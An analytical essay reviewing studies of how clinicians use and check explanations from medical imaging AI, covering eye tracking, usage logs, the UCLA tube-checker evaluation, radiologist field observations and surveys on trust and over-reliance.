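Jackson and colleagues conclude that explanations often increase trust without making it more appropriate. They call trust appropriate when clinicians accept good advice and reject bad advice. "Often" overstates the evidence, since only four of the ten studies that measured trust or similar attitudes found an increase, while three found a decrease and three found no effect. There is better support for the claim that explanations don't make trust more appropriate. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice, though in two others, trust fell when the system explained a wrong answer.

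The benefit of AI advice is much less disputed than the benefit of explaining it. Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found that clinicians working with AI did better than clinicians alone in 76 of 87 comparisons, but that explanations had both good and bad effects. Experiments that compare explained AI with no AI will therefore tend to show a benefit whether or not the explanation helps. The experiments above differ in what they compare explained AI with, and in how much of the advice was wrong.

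| Study | Comparison for the explained output | Wrong AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Furby and colleagues | None without concepts | 30% of images |
| Chanda and colleagues | The diagnosis alone, same clinicians | About 19% of images |
| Ewals and colleagues | The prediction alone, other radiologists | False nodules in 4 of 7 scans |
| Senoner and colleagues | The score alone, other radiologists | 10% of images |
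| Rainey and colleagues | The reader's own first diagnosis | 4 of 30 examinations, by majority opinion |
| Novak and colleagues | No AI, same readers | Not given in the study |

The share of wrong advice in an experiment can change the result even if clinicians react to explanations in the same way. Suppose an explanation makes them 4 percentage points more likely to accept right advice and 8 points more likely to accept wrong advice. If they choose between two diagnoses and a share *p* of the advice is right, their accuracy changes by 4*p* − 8(1 − *p*) points. With 90 percent of the advice right, accuracy rises by 2.8 points. With 70 percent right, it rises by 0.4 points, which most researchers would report as no effect. With 60 percent right, it falls by 0.8 points.

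These reactions are invented, but the results of Chanda and colleagues show the same pattern, in which doctors agreed slightly more often with right diagnoses and perhaps more often with wrong ones. An experiment that finds no change in accuracy may therefore miss an increase in over-reliance. In a hospital whose software is rarely wrong, explanations that encourage agreement will improve average accuracy, but they will also make doctors more likely to accept each of the rare mistakes.

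Explanations also differ in what they let a reader check. A heatmap that marks a possible lesion shows the radiologist which part of the image to check. A list of skin features helps only a doctor who can recognise them, which may be why the least experienced clinicians in that experiment did worse when given one. Jackson and colleagues cite one study in which explanations of individual cases improved performance more than general information about the model's design and accuracy. In another study they cite, such explanations increased agreement with the AI, which helps only when the AI is right.

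Two of the reviewed studies found that experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice from the AI. In a third, explanations helped experts when the AI was uncertain, but did not help less experienced clinicians. However, experts also tend to accept advice less often overall, so they benefit less when the AI is right and they are wrong. Whether explanations help a group of doctors therefore depends partly on how accurate those doctors are without the AI.

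The timing of the advice also matters. Ewals, Rainey and their colleagues asked clinicians for a diagnosis before showing them any AI output, and the clinicians seldom changed it. Hatherley and colleagues recommend this order to prevent over-reliance. But Jackson and colleagues found one study that compared the two orders, and clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation first. Making a diagnosis first may make doctors less likely to accept correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

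Studies can also seem to conflict because they measure different things. Trust fell in the lung study and rose in the skin study, but decisions hardly changed in the first, nor did accuracy in the second. Trust ratings alone would have led to opposite conclusions about explanations. Only five of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed measured attitudes, decisions and performance together. Twelve used simulated AI, two took place in real clinical settings and only one tracked clinicians' use of the AI over time. Doctors who use a system for months may learn when its explanations are unreliable, or may stop reading them.

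Most of these experiments recorded what clinicians decided and how they felt about the system, but not whether they examined the explanation. A radiologist who never looked at the list of nodule features would produce the same result as one who checked every item and found the list unhelpful.

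## Eye tracking and records of what clinicians check

A doctor's decision doesn't show whether they checked the software's advice. A doctor who reads "Found" next to a breathing tube and leaves the tube alone may have compared the marked carina with the X-ray, or may have only glanced at the green overlay. When the software is wrong, a doctor who accepts its verdict may have looked in the right place and misread the image, and a doctor who rejects it may have decided before the verdict appeared. To find out whether doctors checked, researchers have to record what happens between the advice and the answer.

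Eye trackers use cameras to work out where a person is looking. They count fixations, the moments when the eyes hold still on one spot. Dwell time is the total length of fixations within one region, such as the X-ray, and gaze shifts are eye movements between two regions, such as the X-ray and the software's advice. Clicks and mouse movements are easier to record in a hospital, but they don't capture checks made only by looking.

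Looking at something doesn't guarantee that a person recognises it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an early experiment in which Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30 percent of the errors, the radiologists never looked at the nodule, in about 25 percent they looked at it for less than 0.6 seconds, and in the remaining 45 percent they looked for longer and still got it wrong. A doctor could likewise look at a misplaced carina mark without noticing the mistake.

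### An evidence card for chest X-rays

Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tested whether an explanation sends people back to the image. They asked 56 medical students and doctors whether chest X-rays showed a pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Everyone saw the same 24 X-rays with AI advice that the researchers had made up, which was wrong on six of them. Half the participants could click a button to open an evidence card. It named an area to check and signs to look for, such as blunting of the normally sharp corner between the diaphragm and the ribs.

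| X-rays with wrong advice | Without the card | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze shifts between advice and image | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Gaze shifts per second | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Time looking at the image | 4.26 s | 5.12 s |

The card also increased gaze shifts when the advice was right, but only by about half as much, according to the statistical model. People with the card took longer but spent almost the same share of their time on the image, so the card seems to have prolonged the examination more than it redirected attention. Han and colleagues acknowledge that extra gaze shifts can also come from uncertainty or a more demanding display. The wrong advice always accompanied the same six X-rays, so the card may have had a larger effect when the advice was wrong because those images were harder to read.

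The researchers also recorded whether participants did anything to check the advice, such as zooming in on the X-ray or opening the card. On the six X-rays with wrong advice, the decisions divided as follows (the second and fourth rows follow from the published figures):

| Decision on wrong advice | Without the card | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, no recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Accepted after a recorded check | 11.3% | 12.5% |
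| Rejected after a recorded check | 17.3% | 25.0% |
| Rejected, no recorded check | 33.9% | 31.5% |

The fall from 37.5 to 31.0 percent could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.309). The definition of a check also favours the card, because opening the card counted as a check and only one group could open it. Someone who opened the card and never looked back at the X-ray would still not be counted in the first row. The data no longer show which checks were card openings, so nobody can correct for this.

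Participants with the card rejected wrong advice 56.5 percent of the time, compared with 51.2 percent for those without it. The difference is only nine more rejections out of 168 decisions, and Han and colleagues don't treat it as an improvement in diagnosis. In both groups, participants made more than half of their rejections without any recorded check. Many of them had probably checked by eye, since they looked back and forth between the advice and the image several times per X-ray, and a record of clicks alone would not include those checks.

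The researchers wrote the card themselves, and there was no model whose reasoning it could record. It directed readers to where fluid usually collects, which is a sensible place to look whether the advice is right or wrong. A real trace can direct the doctor to the wrong place, such as a misplaced carina mark. The experiment is good evidence that telling clinicians where to look can make them look more, but a general reminder of how to recognise an effusion might have worked just as well.

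### Entries that a doctor can check against the image

Han and colleagues call an explanation verifiable if it lets people check the advice against the original image. A reader can apply the same test to each entry in a trace.

| Entry | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Marked carina | Compare the mark with the fork of the windpipe on the X-ray |
| Distance from tip to carina | Check both marked ends, then measure between them |
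| Confidence calculated by a written rule | Recalculate it from the measurement, then check the measurement on the image |
| Network's own confidence or internal score | No check on the image; compare many scores with the true answers |

In the earlier example of a misplaced carina, "6 cm" looks acceptable on its own. The doctor can find the error only if the display marks the point the software measured from. Even then, the check depends on image quality and the doctor's skill.

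A reader can trace some confidence values further back than others. In the earlier kidney example, the confidence of 0.8 came from a written rule and a recorded volume, so a reader could repeat the calculation and then inspect the kidney's outline. A reader can't break down a neural network's score of 0.8 this way. Researchers can test whether findings with that score are right about 80 percent of the time, but a doctor can't tell from that test whether today's finding is one of the mistakes.

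A radiologist can check whether the area highlighted by a heatmap contains a blood clot, but can't tell from the image whether that area determined the network's output. Likewise, the image can show whether each entry is true of the patient, but not whether it influenced the decision.

Intensive care physicians in one study could not check most of the explanations they were given. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, observed 19 physicians treating a mannequin in a simulation suite. Each physician saw six cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw invented AI advice with four explanations, and could change the doses. One explanation gave the difference in Q-value between the recommended dose and the alternatives. A Q-value is a system's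 internal estimate of how well an action will turn out, which physicians cannot confirm at the bedside. The other three explanations gave the predicted change in mortality, the most important inputs and the most influential training examples.

In two of the six cases, the AI's advice was unsafe because it recommended an extreme dose. Physicians looked at the AI screen more often in those cases, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe advice. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, but the study was too small to confirm this difference. The physicians had good reason to concentrate on the dose, since their training let them recognise an extreme one. The explanations for a given patient were also identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so reading them closely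 would have helped little in spotting a dangerous dose.

The physicians rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their rating of each explanation did not correlate with how often they had looked at it. Such ratings are therefore poor evidence that clinicians use an explanation.

### Dermatologists who disagreed with the software

Dermatologists also look more at an image when they disagree with the software's diagnosis, whether or not the software explains it. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they each diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas. They first saw the images with only the software's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with the diagnosis, named features and outlines of where those features were.

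| Average fixations per image | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and features |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist agreed with the software | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Dermatologist disagreed | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Disagreement added five or six fixations, and the explanation added about three whether clinicians agreed or disagreed. Some of those three may have been on the explanation itself, since the counts include fixations on both the explanation and the skin. It is also unclear whether disagreement leads to a closer look, a closer look leads to disagreement, or difficult images cause both. When the software was wrong, the explanation did not significantly change the number of fixations. Chanda and colleagues note that eye tracking can't show why someone looked at a particular spot.

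Average accuracy was 82.7 percent with the features and 79.9 percent without them, a significant gain, although 20 of the 76 dermatologists did worse with them. The dermatologists always saw the explained version second, so familiarity may have contributed. The system in the group's earlier experiment diagnosed melanoma by counting the features it had found, but to improve accuracy, the researchers gave the new network separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features. A dermatologist could check whether a listed feature was present, but that would not confirm that the diagnosis depended on it.

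### Cancers and nodules that the software did not mark

An explanation can't direct anyone to a finding that the software has missed. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked ten experienced readers of mammograms in the British screening programme. They read 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with marks from commercial software. The readers typically detected 71 percent of the 14 cancers that the software missed when they read without it, and 39 percent when they read with it.

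Their eye movements changed much less than their accuracy. On the missed cancers, the rate of fixations fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a typical reading time of 25 seconds for cases without marks, so the difference is less than one fixation per case. A hospital could easily overlook such a small change, even though the readers were missing many more cancers.

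The readers handled false marks better, which at least gave them something to examine and dismiss. On the 14 healthy cases where the software had marked something suspicious, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21 to 39 percent.

Correct marks generally make readers look longer at the abnormality, but their effect on the rest of the search varies. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 12 radiologists looked at cancers on mammograms for 5.4 seconds with AI and 4.4 seconds without it. With AI, their fixations covered less of the breast, 9.5 percent compared with 11.1 percent, but their overall accuracy improved. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, by Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), three radiologists read chest X-rays with simulated AI boxes. When a box correctly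 marked a nodule, they looked at the nodule for 1.3 seconds longer and, by contrast, covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

One of the three radiologists spent about 5 seconds on X-rays with a correct box, compared with 13 to 15 seconds for the other two, and looked at about half of the lungs. On 12 X-rays where the nodule had no box, this radiologist was right twice with the display and eight times without it. That looks like over-reliance combined with little searching. But the same radiologist was also quick in the session without boxes, and was the most accurate of the three there on the X-rays that had correct boxes in the other session, so a short viewing time doesn't prove carelessness.

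### Logs from working systems

A hospital can't easily fit its doctors with eye trackers, but software can record what they do with a mouse. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, obtained these records for a neural network that looks for blood clots in the lungs. When the network finds one, it sends the radiologist an alert with a preview of the key image and a heatmap over the suspicious region. Among 148 radiologists, the typical one moved the mouse over that image in 32 percent of alerts.

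The radiologists may still have looked at the evidence in the other 68 percent, because they could see the preview without moving the mouse and also had the full scan. For a typical radiologist, 99.7 percent of alerts arrived after the scan was open. The log records every hover as lasting one minute, so it can't distinguish a glance from a careful look.

How often radiologists used the preview had no simple relation to how often they agreed with the software.

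| Share of alerts where the radiologist hovered over the image | Agreement when the software reported a clot |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group tended to bypass the software and the last group examined its findings critically. That is plausible, but the radiologists chose how much to use the preview and may have differed in other ways. Without an independent diagnosis for each scan, the agreement rates also can't show which group was right more often. For the same reason, it is unclear why radiologists rejected 30 percent of the reported clots in the first year and 12 percent by the second. They may have learned when the software was reliable, or they may have stopped questioning it.

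Users may rarely open an explanation when they have to do it themselves. *Effectiveness and usage of a decision support system to improve stroke prevention* describes a trial of software for general practitioners. The software, which did not analyse images, displayed 3,848 notifications, and the doctors clicked on 188 (5 percent) to read the information and advice. Use was highest in the first month and then declined steadily. Some doctors never clicked, while others opened nearly every notification.

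No published log appears to show how often clinicians open the trace of a vision system with a knowledge base. The record of slider changes in the dermatology experiment with a concept bottleneck model comes close, but it includes only the concepts clinicians disputed, not those they checked and agreed with. Doctors can check the overlay in SimpleMind's tube checker without opening anything, so counting clicks would not be enough. Researchers would need eye tracking to see whether doctors looked at the carina as well as the overlay's colour.

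## Hospital use, surveys and interviews

Intensive care doctors at UCLA used SimpleMind's tube checker on real patients from June 2021 to November 2022. In *Integration and evaluation of chest X-ray artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Wong, Homer and colleagues (2023) compared the checker's messages with radiologists' reports and surveyed its users, but no eye tracker or log recorded what the doctors checked. Other researchers have watched radiologists work with AI or interviewed them about explanations. More of this evidence concerns what clinicians say about explanations than what they do with them.

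### The tube checker at UCLA

An intensive care doctor usually looks at a new X-ray at the bedside within minutes and moves a misplaced tube immediately. A radiologist also writes a formal report, but it may arrive late. The developers wanted the checker to help the bedside doctor before the report arrived. Its overlay and message appeared in the hospital's image archive three to four minutes after the X-ray did. Only doctors taking part in the evaluation could order the check, and they ordered it for 214 X-rays, about three a week.

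| Message | Tube misplaced | Tube correctly placed |
|---|---|---|
| "Position Alert" or "Not Found" | 21 | 29 |
| "Found" | 3 | 161 |

The alerts were right in 21 of 50 cases (42 percent), and "Found" was right in 161 of 164 (98 percent). The second figure is high partly because most of the tubes were in the right place. Software that displayed "Found" for every X-ray would have been right 89 percent of the time. The checker caught 21 of the 24 misplaced tubes (88 percent), compared with 95 percent in the developers' earlier test. Because so few tubes were misplaced, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69 to 96 percent.

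One of the missed tubes was a real case of the carina error that an earlier section described as hypothetical. The software found the tip of the tube correctly but marked the carina about a centimetre too low, so it calculated a safe height and displayed "Found" even though the tip was close to the carina. In the other two misses, the software also marked the carina, the tip or both inaccurately.

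In 22 of the 29 false alerts, the software reported a misplaced tube, mainly because other devices obscured the tip or the carina. In the other seven, it failed to detect a tube that overlapped with wires. For the 174 X-rays with both measurements, the software and the radiologist typically differed by 0.6 cm on the height of the tip, enough to change the result for a tube near the edge of the safe zone.

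When radiologists disagreed with the overlay, their main complaint was that it placed the carina too low. Wong and colleagues suspect that the people who labelled the training images marked the carina in a slightly different place than the radiologists would. If so, the carina network had learned its task well, but "carina" in the record referred to a slightly different place than it did for the radiologists.

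This is good evidence that visible intermediate results can help developers. A radiologist who saw only the word "Found" could have reported that the verdict was wrong, but not that the carina was the problem. The developers now knew which network to improve. But the radiologists found this pattern while writing comments for an evaluation, which is different from noticing a misplaced mark at the bedside.

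### What the evaluation left unmeasured

Wong and colleagues write that the safe zone explains how the software identifies a misplaced tube, "aiding in user confidence and adoption". But the doctors saw only the overlay and a message, not the knowledge base or the blackboard, so the results provide little evidence about the value of the full trace.

They also don't show whether the overlay helped doctors catch errors. Before the hospital evaluation, the developers planned to assess the software's impact on intensive care doctors and radiologists separately, according to Radiology Business' *AI inspects endotracheal tube placement on chest X-rays*. But intensive care doctors at UCLA don't record their own readings of X-rays, so Wong and colleagues couldn't compare them with the radiologists' readings. For some of the 21 correct alerts, the doctor may have already noticed the problem. The overlay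 may have helped doctors dismiss some of the 29 false alerts, or led them to move tubes that were fine.

As a simple test, doctors could have recorded a verdict during the three or four minutes before the overlay appeared, and another after seeing it. Changes from wrong to right, and from right to wrong, would have shown how the software affected their verdicts.

The radiologists' reports were also not fully independent of the software. Wong and colleagues asked radiologists to state in each report whether the AI overlay "was/was not consistent with my interpretation". The overlay might have influenced radiologists who looked at it before deciding, which would make the software look more accurate. Some radiologists finished their report before the overlay was ready and added the comment later, so their original readings are better evidence.

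After an alert, the researchers also checked whether someone had moved the tube by the time of the next X-ray. A moved tube is weak evidence that the alert was right, because a doctor might have moved it in response to the alert. They describe no such check for "Found", so a misplaced tube that both the software and the radiologist overlooked would have counted as a success.

The survey went to all 17 clinicians who had used the checker, but only seven replied, three radiologists and four intensive care doctors. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating was 4.1 for whether the output agreed with their assessment, 4.0 for whether it increased their confidence, 3.6 for whether it made them more effective, and 3.1 for whether it made them more productive. The ten who didn't reply may have been less enthusiastic.

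None of the eight statements addressed whether the overlay had ever revealed a mistake by the software or the clinician. Greater confidence helps only when the verdict is right, and a green overlay on one of the three missed tubes could have reassured a doctor who was about to look again.

*Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024) describes discussions with hospital staff about possible AI tools for checking feeding tubes. Staff thought that an overlay marking the tube and landmarks such as the carina would make less experienced clinicians faster and more confident. But they saw more clinical value in detecting dangerous findings or human errors than in boosting confidence or speed. They also doubted that the AI would save time, since they would still examine the X-ray themselves. These were expectations about proposed tools, so they don't show how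 carefully staff would check a tool they had used for months.

Two years after the UCLA evaluation, Novak and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet explored how such software affects clinicians' accuracy. They ran their own experiment outside routine care and found that the overlay helped most with badly misplaced tubes.

### Radiologists and results without reasons

Field research gives a better view of how checking happens in practice. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed work in a large American teaching hospital for more than 500 hours over ten months. They studied 40 radiologists in three departments, watched more than 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. Each department used a neural network that gave results without reasons. Radiologists made their own judgement first and then looked at the software's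 result, which usually differed from theirs.

| Department | Result shown | Usual response to disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Circles around possible nodules on a CT scan | Examine the marked area and reconsider |
| Breast cancer | Shapes around suspicious areas on a mammogram | Look briefly and dismiss the result |
| Bone age | An age in years and months | Look at the X-ray again and keep the original answer |

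Only the lung radiologists regularly questioned the output in a way that could change their minds. They zoomed in on each circle, scrolled through neighbouring slices, adjusted the contrast and compared the images with older scans. One radiologist examined three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. Another concluded that two marks were normal bone protruding from the chest wall. When a technical fault made the results unavailable, a third radiologist put the case aside to wait for them.

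None of these radiologists knew why the software had drawn a circle, but they could examine the tissue inside it and decide for themselves. Doctors can therefore check an output without an explanation of how the software produced it when the output points to something they can examine.

The breast department shows that marking a location isn't always enough. The mammogram software also marked specific areas, but radiologists often dismissed the marks as harmless tissue they had already considered. Each radiologist assessed more than 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on a case. An extra 30 seconds per patient to check the marks carefully would add at least 50 minutes to the day. Radiologists also had less to gain from the software, because finding an abnormality was often easier than deciding whether it was malignant, and the marks didn't help with that decision.

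The bone-age radiologists had little they could investigate. They compare one X-ray of a child's hand with a book of standard images spaced a year apart, but the software gave answers such as "11 years 8 months". They wondered which bones it was using, and one said they might disagree with it if it was relying on the wrist. Lebovitz and colleagues learned from published research that the underlying algorithm could produce maps of the most relevant areas, but the hospital hadn't installed that feature. A faithful map would have helped show whether the software was relying on the wrist, and might have given the radiologists a reason to accept or reject the result that they couldn't get from the X-ray alone.

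Good test results didn't lead radiologists to rely on the software. In published studies, the bone-age tool's classifications of "normal" or "abnormal" had matched those of specialists in more than 95 percent of cases, yet the radiologists rarely changed their answers. The experience of the breast and bone-age departments suggests that good performance isn't enough to make users accept a tool without explanations, although one leader of AI research at the hospital thought it would be.

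In all three departments, using the software took extra time, even for simple cases. The lung radiologists considered the time well spent, while a breast radiologist called the software "just another step for me to do". Lebovitz and colleagues didn't measure the extra time. They also lacked long-term results for patients, so it isn't known whether the lung radiologists' checks led to better diagnoses. In one case, a breast radiologist had called a patient back because of an area the software hadn't marked. A colleague later judged the area benign, so following the software might have spared the patient a second visit.

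Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that explanations may enable doctors to engage with AI but won't guarantee it. They suggest that engagement depends on whether the software reduces doctors' uncertainty, how much time the doctors have and what else they can examine. Like the lung radiologists, an intensive care doctor using the tube checker has a marked point to inspect, but has only one X-ray and little time. It is therefore unclear from the field study how often such a doctor would check the carina.

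### Mock explanations for cancer staging

In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) asked whether adding explanations to the software would make radiologists more willing to adopt it. Ten radiologists from eight British institutions assessed scans of patients with lung cancer to determine the cancer's stage, which depends on the main tumour, the lymph nodes and any spread to other parts of the body.

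Each radiologist gave a stage for three cases before seeing any AI output. They then saw a recommended stage, followed by an explanation, and could change their answer after either one. The explanation was a heatmap for one case, a plot of how the system supposedly grouped cases or findings (a concept plot) for another, and a decision tree showing the steps from findings to stage for the third. The recommendations and explanations were mock-ups based on a consultant radiologist's reports. For each participant, the researchers altered one recommendation to create a disagreement.

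The participants rated their willingness to adopt the system from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning that the explanation made no difference.

| Explanation | Median willingness to adopt | More willing with the explanation | Stage changes after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Concept plot | 4.5 | 9 of 10 | 1 |
| Decision tree | 4 | 8 of 10 | 0 |

All three explanations significantly increased willingness to adopt the system, but only one staging decision changed after an explanation. The ratings call for some caution because all ten sets of participants' initials given in the paper match those of its co-authors, who may have been more interested in explainable AI than other radiologists. The usefulness test compared the ratings with 1, meaning no useful information, so even a 2 out of 5 counted in favour of the explanation. The median ratings of 3.5 to 4 are more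 informative than the test's statistical significance.

A single change in about 30 cases could mean that the radiologists ignored the explanations, or that they were usually right already. If they staged nine in ten cases correctly on their own, only three of the 30 answers needed correcting, and the recommendation, which came first, might already have prompted some of those corrections. In the decision-tree cases, nobody had changed their answer after the recommendation, so there were no mistaken changes for the tree to reverse.

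The radiologists' confidence suggests they used some of the explanations. Heatmaps and decision trees changed confidence only when the radiologist had disagreed with the recommendation, which is when a reason is most useful. With concept plots, only one participant who already agreed became more confident. But a change in confidence doesn't show whether the radiologist's judgement was sound. That would require comparing each answer with the correct stage, separately for the altered and unaltered recommendations, because "no change" includes both radiologists who rightly kept a correct answer after a bad explanation and those who kept a wrong answer despite a good one.

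Baskerville and colleagues offer two other reasons for the small effect. The radiologists had little time to develop trust in the system, and they could often work out from the recommended stage which lesions the system must have counted. In those cases, the explanation added little. A doctor can likewise infer from a chest X-ray verdict such as "tube too high" roughly where the software located the tip.

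The interviews showed that developers who choose explanations by their ratings might discard the ones that best expose the system's mistakes. One mock explanation showed that the system relied on an oversimplified rule about a lesion's distance from the main tumour. Explanations should reveal such flaws, but participants often blamed them on the explanation instead of the system. The concept plots were also hard to read, which also contributed to their low popularity.

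Six participants preferred heatmaps, mainly because they were easy to use and appeared directly on the scan. Decision trees explained more of the staging but took more effort to read. Participants wanted to choose how much detail they saw and to see more for complex cases. SimpleMind could similarly show only the overlay at first and let a doctor open the measurements when something looked wrong.

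### Faster reports with written reasoning

Myronenko and colleagues tested NVIDIA's chest X-ray model with two radiologists who each had more than ten years of experience. The radiologists read ten X-rays, two normal and eight abnormal, under three conditions. For each X-ray, they first dictated a report without AI. After a short distraction, they saw the model's list of abnormalities. After another distraction, they saw its full reasoning and a structured report that they could copy and edit.

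On a scale from 1 to 5, the radiologists rated the reasoning about 4.5 for correct statements about key observations and 4.7 for the absence of unsupported claims. The average time for an abnormal X-ray fell from about 5.5 minutes without AI to about 2.5 minutes with the reasoning and report. Myronenko and colleagues present the shorter times and greater confidence as benefits of full reasoning traces.

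The design can't show whether the three minutes saved came from the reasoning, familiarity with the X-ray, copying or some combination of these. The reasoning always came last, when the radiologists had already examined the X-ray and dictated a report on it, so they would probably have needed less time on a third viewing even without AI. They could also copy most of the new report instead of dictating it.

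Some results suggest that copying mattered a great deal. For normal X-rays, the times were nearly the same, because hospital reporting software already supplies a template that needs few changes. The time saving appeared where there was more text to write. The radiologists also mostly disagreed that the list of abnormalities had saved them time, although they had seen the X-ray before. They explained that they still had to find and describe each abnormality, work that a finished report reduces.

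A fairer experiment would randomise the order and use different X-rays in each condition. In one condition, readers would receive the list of abnormalities and a report to copy. In another, they would also receive the reasoning, so any difference between those two conditions would be due to the reasoning. With only two readers and ten X-rays, however, even this design would give an imprecise answer.

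The reasoning text also contained findings that the list couldn't include. In one case, it described a rightward shift of the windpipe that a radiologist had overlooked. In another, it listed heart failure as a possible explanation for an enlarged heart and widespread cloudiness in the lungs, which led a reader to reconsider. Both were useful, but a short list of additional findings and possible diagnoses might have helped just as much.

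The survey asked the radiologists whether they would re-examine an X-ray if the AI disagreed with them. When they were shown the AI's full reasoning, most strongly agreed that they would. They also said that the AI hadn't biased them towards wrong conclusions. The first answer is a prediction of their own behaviour, and they may have been biased without noticing. Researchers could have tested both answers by including a few deliberately wrong reports, then counting how often the radiologists looked again and checking whether they removed the false finding before submitting the report. The radiologists did lower their ratings when the model mentioned a tube that wasn't there, so they caught at least that mistake.

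### Wanting explanations and using them

Doctors have long said that they want explanations. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians about computer systems that give medical advice. The physicians rated the importance of 15 possible requirements from −2 to 2. The ability to explain diagnoses and treatment decisions ranked first, with an average of 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked second to last, at −0.45.

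Physicians in the survey didn't have to choose between explanations and accuracy, so their answers don't show which they valued more. Teach and Shortliffe write that physicians would reject dogmatic advice from even an impressively accurate system. But a physician might think perfection unnecessary and still prefer an unexplained system that is right 95 percent of the time to an explained one that is right 80 percent of the time. The sample was also unusual, since 85 of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing. The other 61 came from a group of 149, most of whom didn't reply.

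Teach and Shortliffe advised developers to make explanations "understandable and persuasive". That advice suited systems like MYCIN, which cited the rules they had applied, better than it suits post-hoc explanations.

More recent evidence on trust is mixed. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, reviewed ten studies published by March 2023. Explanations increased trust in five, had varied effects in two and showed no clear effect in three. They concluded that a majority found an increase, but this is true only if the two with varied effects are counted. Every study had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one included only two physicians. Most measured trust by asking clinicians about it, and none tried to establish how much trust was appropriate.

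One of the reviewed studies, by Gaube and colleagues, shows that performance can improve with little change in attitudes. They gave 223 physicians chest X-rays with or without marks that explained the advice. Physicians who weren't radiologists diagnosed more accurately with the marks (*p* = 0.042), but the marks had little effect on their trust or on their confidence in their own diagnoses. In another reviewed study, by Naiseh and colleagues, 41 medical practitioners were more inclined to accept chemotherapy recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify the wrong ones.

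An earlier study by the same team looked at how physicians and pharmacists handled explanations. Some skipped them because they were uninteresting, slow to read or apparently redundant. Others misunderstood them or used them only to confirm what they already believed. Those seeking confirmation weren't looking for mistakes, even though they read the explanations and would appear in a log as users.

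Doctors' stated trust in a system can differ from how much they check it, partly because giving a high rating takes a few seconds, while checking takes time in every case, including the many in which the software is right. Trust can also reduce checking, since a doctor who believes a verdict has less reason to question it. An explanation that makes a system seem competent could therefore raise its ratings and lead doctors to check it less.

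Clinicians may also trust an explanation because it resembles their own reasoning, as the melanoma experiment suggested. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic while they tried out a system that suggested which of four treatments an invented patient might need. The psychologists' trust grew when the system listed evidence for and against each prediction, much as they would, and presented scores in a familiar clinical format. But they trusted it only for low-risk tasks, such as screening before an interview, and wanted continuing evidence of its performance.

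Doctors can also want explanations that they rarely use. A radiologist may need a reason only when the software gives a surprising answer, as participants in the PET-CT study suggested when they asked for more detail in complex cases. Low use would then be sensible, provided that doctors look more closely when the software is wrong. A surprising answer prompts them to do so, but many errors don't look surprising. At UCLA, the software labelled 164 X-rays "Found", but on three of them it had missed the tube and marked the wrong place. The message was the same on all 164, so doctors would have had to notice the misplaced marks to catch the errors.
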